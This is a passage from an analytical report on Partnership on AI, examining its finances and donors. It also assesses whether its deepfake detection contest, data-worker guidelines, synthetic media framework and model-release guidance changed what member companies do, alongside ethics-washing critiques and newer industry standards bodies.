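| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

PAI built up $13.9 million in its first two years, when it had large grants and few staff. It then spent more than it received for five years in a row, using up $7.3 million, over half of that reserve. These deficits were not necessarily a sign of trouble, because the founding companies had made multi-year grants, and a nonprofit often records such a grant as revenue when the donor promises it, then spends the money later. But PAI could not have kept running deficits like these for many more years.

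In its 2023 report, Partnership on AI (PAI) said it had spent $8 million, with $5.2 million going to programmes, research and policy, $1.7 million to governance and administration, and $1.1 million to partnership development. The total matches its tax return. PAI left out its revenue, which was $1.5 million lower, so readers of the report could not have seen the deficit. In 2024 PAI had its first surplus since 2018, but that year's report gave only percentages.

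### Where the money came from

Partnership on AI reported the same three percentages for its spending and its revenue in 2024. It spent 80% on programmes, research and policy, 14% on governance and administration and 6% on partnership development. It received 80% of its revenue from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied one set of figures into the other's place.

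The 2024 tax return matches PAI's revenue split more closely than its spending split. Contributions made up 93% of revenue, close to the 94% that PAI attributed to companies and philanthropy together. Rent brought in another 6%, or $523,230, probably from subletting part of an office that cost PAI $637,513 that year. In the return, PAI classed all spending outside programmes, 24% of the total, as management and none as fundraising. This may be consistent with the 6% for partnership development, since recruiting Partners is not always fundraising, but PAI replaced that category with one called "fundraising" in its 2025 report.

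The public version of the return does not name donors, so it cannot be used to check the most important figure, the 80% from companies. If that figure is right, companies gave about $7.2 million in 2024. For 2025, Partnership on AI reported 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy, again without dollar amounts. The company share may really have fallen that much, because the organization had been seeking foundation funding since 2024, or the 80% may have been wrong.

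The return shows that PAI depends on large donors. It received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024. To test how broad its support is, a charity reports on the tax form how much each donor gave above 2% of its total support, excluding governments and publicly supported charities. For PAI, the threshold was about $701,000 over the five years, and the amounts above it totaled $15 million, or 45% of all contributions. The large donors' full share was higher, because this total excludes the first $701,000 from each. These donors could be companies or private foundations.

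PAI declined to tell Wired what Baidu had paid. Wired estimated each company's payment by assuming that the 23 for-profit members had supplied nearly all of the $8.1 million projected for 2019, an average of about $350,000. Using PAI's actual revenue lowers the average to about $267,000, and any money from foundations would lower it further.

More is known about the foundations, because they report their own grants. An older funding page by Partnership on AI (PAI) names Luminate, Pivotal Ventures, Knight, Sloan, MacArthur and Ford. In 2022 MacArthur gave $250,000 for general operations, Knight gave $200,000 for work on AI in journalism and Ford gave $125,000 for work on giving workers a voice in AI, according to Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits. These three grants made up 10% of PAI's contributions that year. Cause IQ counts three more grants but gives no details. Granted AI, a site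 that draws on foundations' tax filings, lists $250,000 from the Annie E. Casey Foundation for 2024.

Some of these grants were for specific tasks. Knight paid PAI to develop standards for responsible AI use by local newsrooms and technology platforms, and to "evaluate their adoption by the industry". PAI published its newsroom guide, but its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no such evaluation.

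## Whether member companies changed what they do

PAI's annual reports contain no general evaluation of its effect on companies, so its claim of influence rests on individual cases. Each case needs evidence of what a company did differently and why, preferably from someone with no stake in the answer. Four projects are documented well enough to examine: a contest to detect fake video, guidelines for buying data work, the synthetic media framework, and guidance on releasing foundation models.

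### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Lyons defended PAI against Access Now's criticism by citing the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to write software that can tell real videos from ones faked with AI. Facebook, Microsoft, PAI and academics from eight universities launched it on 5 September 2019, according to Meta AI, the AI division of Facebook's parent company. By December the contest offered 115,000 training videos made with paid actors and $1 million in prizes.

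PAI's role was to oversee the contest. It set up a Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity, which took this on as its first project. WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* lists eight initial members: Facebook and Microsoft, three news organisations (the BBC, the New York Times and CBC/Radio-Canada), and the nonprofits WITNESS, First Draft and XPRIZE. News organisations and a human rights group therefore had a say in a contest that Facebook had created, but two of the organisers also sat on the committee overseeing it.

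The results were modest. The winners reached 82% accuracy, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*, but the winning software was right only 65% of the time on videos the competitors had not seen. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge*, which reported the lower figure, concluded that the contest had produced few if any usable insights.

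PAI kept working on the problem, holding workshops on detection tools in May 2020 with about 40 people from journalism, human rights, technology and other fields, which it described in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*. A year later, PAI and WITNESS asked journalists and activists in Africa and South America who should have access to such tools. Reporters need access to benefit from a detector, but a forger with access can adjust a fake until it passes. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) examined this conflict in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* and noted that detectors often do badly on media found outside the laboratory.

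Claire Leibowicz, who led PAI's part in the contest, later interviewed participants in PAI's synthetic media work. In *Regulating Reality* (2025), she reports that one, from civil society, was surprised at how little detection had improved since the contest. Another, from the media, had concluded that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors".

The contest gave researchers a public data set and led some participants to distrust detectors. It did not by itself change how Facebook or Microsoft ran a product. Facebook announced a policy on manipulated media in January 2020, while the contest was running, but Leibowicz attributes the platforms' policies of that period to worry about the coming US election.

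### Data enrichment and the workers in Kenya

In spring 2021 PAI published a white paper on how AI developers' decisions affect the people who label and judge their data. It drew on five workshops with more than 30 professionals, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Intel. PAI then discussed the findings at internal meetings with several industry Partners, so the advice reached companies that were buying this work.

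OpenAI's later conduct tests how well that advice worked. In January 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, a data-labelling company working for OpenAI, had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less toxic. The workshops PAI had held for OpenAI staff and others did not prevent this arrangement, as OpenAI signed the contracts in late 2021, months after its staff attended.

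In its report for 2023, Partnership on AI presented OpenAI's commitment to follow the Partnership's data enrichment guidelines as a change in practice. The commitment covered the development of "ChatGPT4" and later versions. The Partnership did not say when OpenAI made the commitment or what OpenAI then changed, such as pay, contract terms or support for workers who handle disturbing material. It also did not mention TIME's reporting on Sama's work for OpenAI, although Sama was also a Partner and, like OpenAI, was listed under civil society.

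OpenAI's commitment may still have been real. The most plausible explanation is that PAI deserves part of the credit, because it had a written standard ready when press coverage put OpenAI under pressure to treat data workers better. But no published evidence separates the effect of the standard from that of the press coverage, and the commitment does not prove that workers' conditions improved.

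DeepMind is a better example. In November 2022 it published rules it had developed with PAI after the white paper. They required its researchers to pay data workers above the local living wage, run a pilot before launching a task, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep a channel open for their questions. This fits PAI's definition of a change in practice, because DeepMind adopted specific rules and named PAI's work as a reason. But the evidence comes only from DeepMind and PAI, which both benefit from reporting a change. An auditor or the workers would have to confirm that researchers follow the rules.

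Two years later, in 2024, PAI was still working on the relationship between AI companies and their contractors. It released guidance on dealing with data vendors, and a template for disclosing how workers are treated, for public comment. These documents address the weak point in the Kenyan case, where OpenAI bought the work but another company employed the people doing it.

### The Synthetic Media Framework

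PAI asked more of companies with this framework than with anything else it published, because every supporter had to write a case study. All 18 supporters did so. PAI published 15 of their case studies in 2024, along with one of its own, and the last three, from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa, in 2025. Google was among the last to deliver, although PAI had already named it as a supporter in the report for 2023.

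PAI has no power over Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, so getting them to describe their decisions publicly against a common set of recommendations is an achievement. But PAI wrote in its 2024 report that supporters explored how the recommendations "could be applied" to real cases, which does not mean they changed anything in response.

Much of what the framework recommends was under way before PAI launched it in February 2023. It recommends transparency about AI-generated media, including technical signals that travel with a file and record where it came from. Leibowicz recounts that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the New York Times had begun work on such signals in 2020, so Adobe and Microsoft could support the framework by continuing their own project. The BBC's case study describes how it used face swapping, a new technique, to hide the identity of interviewees. Journalists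 had a duty to protect their sources long before the framework existed.

Meta came closer to crediting PAI. When it announced in February 2024 that it would label AI-generated images on its platforms, it wrote that the invisible markers in its own images were in line with PAI's best practices. This is useful evidence because Meta chose to mention PAI when publicly explaining a product decision. It shows that the product and the guidance agreed, but not which came first, and Meta had helped develop common standards through PAI.

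OpenAI's praise is less informative because it doesn't mention anything the company did differently. In the 2023 report, its former head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, called the recommendations a step towards dealing together with "the global challenges presented by AI progress". Lama Ahmad, also of OpenAI, used the same phrase in the 2024 report.

Companies also had other reasons to label AI-generated media by then. Many of the largest AI developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 that included marking such media, and the EU's AI Act requires labelling. A convincing case for PAI's influence would involve a company doing something that the framework recommends but neither the White House nor the EU had asked for, perhaps getting consent from people whose likeness appears in a video.

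### Guidance on releasing foundation models

In October 2023 PAI published guidance on releasing foundation models safely, with recommendations that varied by type of model and release. More than 50 organisations helped develop it. By the end of the year PAI had counted more than ten endorsements and three citations by Partners in their own work. Pineau particularly praised its treatment of open models, which anyone can download. Meta was releasing its own models that way, so the guidance may simply have suited its existing strategy.

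In 2025 PAI published a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release. It examined what companies were doing and where they had difficulty, a kind of follow-up that PAI's earlier work lacked. PAI's annual report for that year mentions that NIST cited the study, but it gives none of the findings and leaves out whether developers were documenting more than before.

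The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, independently measures something close to this by scoring large developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, and companies disclosed among the least about the effects of models after release. The researchers had added new questions and new companies, so part of the fall comes from a harder test. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that PAI's guidance had made thorough documentation normal. IBM, a founding member of PAI, scored 95, but other founding members scored far lower, so membership does not explain IBM's result.

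Since 2025 the EU has also had a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to comply with the AI Act. PAI contributed to the code. If documentation improves after this, the law will be a more likely cause than voluntary guidance, although PAI could claim some credit for what the law requires of companies.

### Interviews with the people involved

The most detailed outside study of PAI's methods is by Leibowicz, who did it as a doctoral student at Oxford while working full time for PAI. She had also led both projects it examines, the detection contest and the synthetic media framework. She discloses these ties and states that PAI had no editorial control. She interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in the projects: seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers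 in North America and Europe, whom she included partly because they might be more critical.

Participants valued PAI's partial independence. One said that PAI "is ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there was "just enough distance", because PAI would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry. Several said that trust grows slowly, through conversations that start early in a project. A media executive said that with enough trust, people stop defending corporate positions and start solving problems. PAI might plausibly influence individuals in this way, and they could then argue for its recommendations inside their companies.

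The interviewees were much less positive about whether voluntary guidance changes companies. An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though helpful for understanding why companies sign them. A policymaker said companies love voluntary standards because nobody enforces them. Others saw a narrower use for guidance in bringing companies closer together and giving lawmakers something tested to build on. Leibowicz also reports that a civil society participant had seen companies' willingness to take part in such work shift, partly because of the threat of regulation and political opposition to content moderation.

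Her sample leans towards people who believe in this kind of work, and several people she invited declined because of restrictions from their employers. The participants' doubts therefore deserve more weight than their praise. They had chosen to work with PAI, yet they told one of its own staff that voluntary rules have little force. The paper gives no example of a product that a company changed because of PAI.

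### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics go further and argue that bodies like PAI help companies avoid change. This is usually called ethics washing, which means using talk about ethics to avoid regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI Partner, made the argument in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). He argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that ban or sharply restrict a product. In his view, research on making AI "fair" helps these companies because it treats a harmful product as something to adjust, and respected universities and charities lend the research credibility.

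Ochigame's evidence about PAI comes mainly from one episode. In November 2018 PAI asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such scores altogether and objected that PAI's draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. PAI added a sentence on many experts' view that a score alone can never justify detention, but kept its list of minimum requirements. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say", but he kept the lab in PAI.

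This testimony from inside a member organisation is valuable, and emails written at the time support it. It is not evidence that PAI was protecting its funders' products, because, as Ochigame points out, none of the major companies in PAI sold risk scores for pretrial decisions. In April 2019, VentureBeat reported, PAI called for courts to suspend the use of these tools, which was much closer to what the Media Lab researchers had wanted than its earlier position.

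*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares PAI with the research council that American tobacco companies created in the 1950s. The council funded much sound research and used it as proof of social responsibility, while rejecting proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. The comparison is a useful warning that an organization with a self-interested purpose can still produce good papers. But the tobacco companies' motives became known through documents released in lawsuits, and no comparable documents exist for PAI. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent, but argue that industry money distorts research regardless. Their evidence about PAI's influence is quoted from Ochigame's article and Access Now's letter, so the paper adds an argument against PAI but no new facts.

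In a 2019 interview with VentureBeat, Lyons accepted that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry" and asked them to judge it by its work. She said that AI researchers, not the companies' communications departments, had founded PAI, and that companies could not veto work that made them look bad. Companies may be unable to veto individual papers, but they do not need a veto if PAI never takes a position on the product in question, as with facial recognition.

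She also said organisations would "feel compelled to enact these standards" because they had helped to set them. PAI's own figures allow a rough test of this. More than 50 organisations helped with the synthetic media framework and as many with the foundation model guidance, but only 18 signed the framework and just over ten endorsed the guidance in its first months. Only a minority of contributors seem to have committed, even on paper, to the standards they helped write.

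### Other bodies set up by AI companies

Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, is on none of PAI's printed lists of Partners. The 2019 and 2020 lists predate the company, which was founded in 2021, but it is also missing from those for 2023, 2024 and 2025. PAI's reports give no reason, and a company may stay out of a voluntary body for ordinary reasons such as cost or staff time. Without Anthropic, PAI's membership no longer covers all the companies whose conduct matters most.

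In 2023 Anthropic formed the Frontier Model Forum with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*. The other four were all PAI Partners and stayed in PAI afterwards.

A more ambitious plan followed in September 2026. Stan (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the three companies intend to create the authority by early 2027. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the Trump administration did not agree on an order to provide it. The reports do not describe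 what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

These plans suggest that three leading developers wanted something for their most powerful models that PAI does not provide. They do not prove that PAI failed, since a company can belong to several organisations, and PAI covers subjects such as newsrooms and data workers that a testing body probably would not cover.

The new body may also lack the civil society and university representation that PAI has. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His objection was about who writes the rules and who gets to take part. PAI's board and committee seats for civil society groups and universities partly answer that objection. But none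 of its annual reports describes PAI testing a model before release or certifying an auditor.
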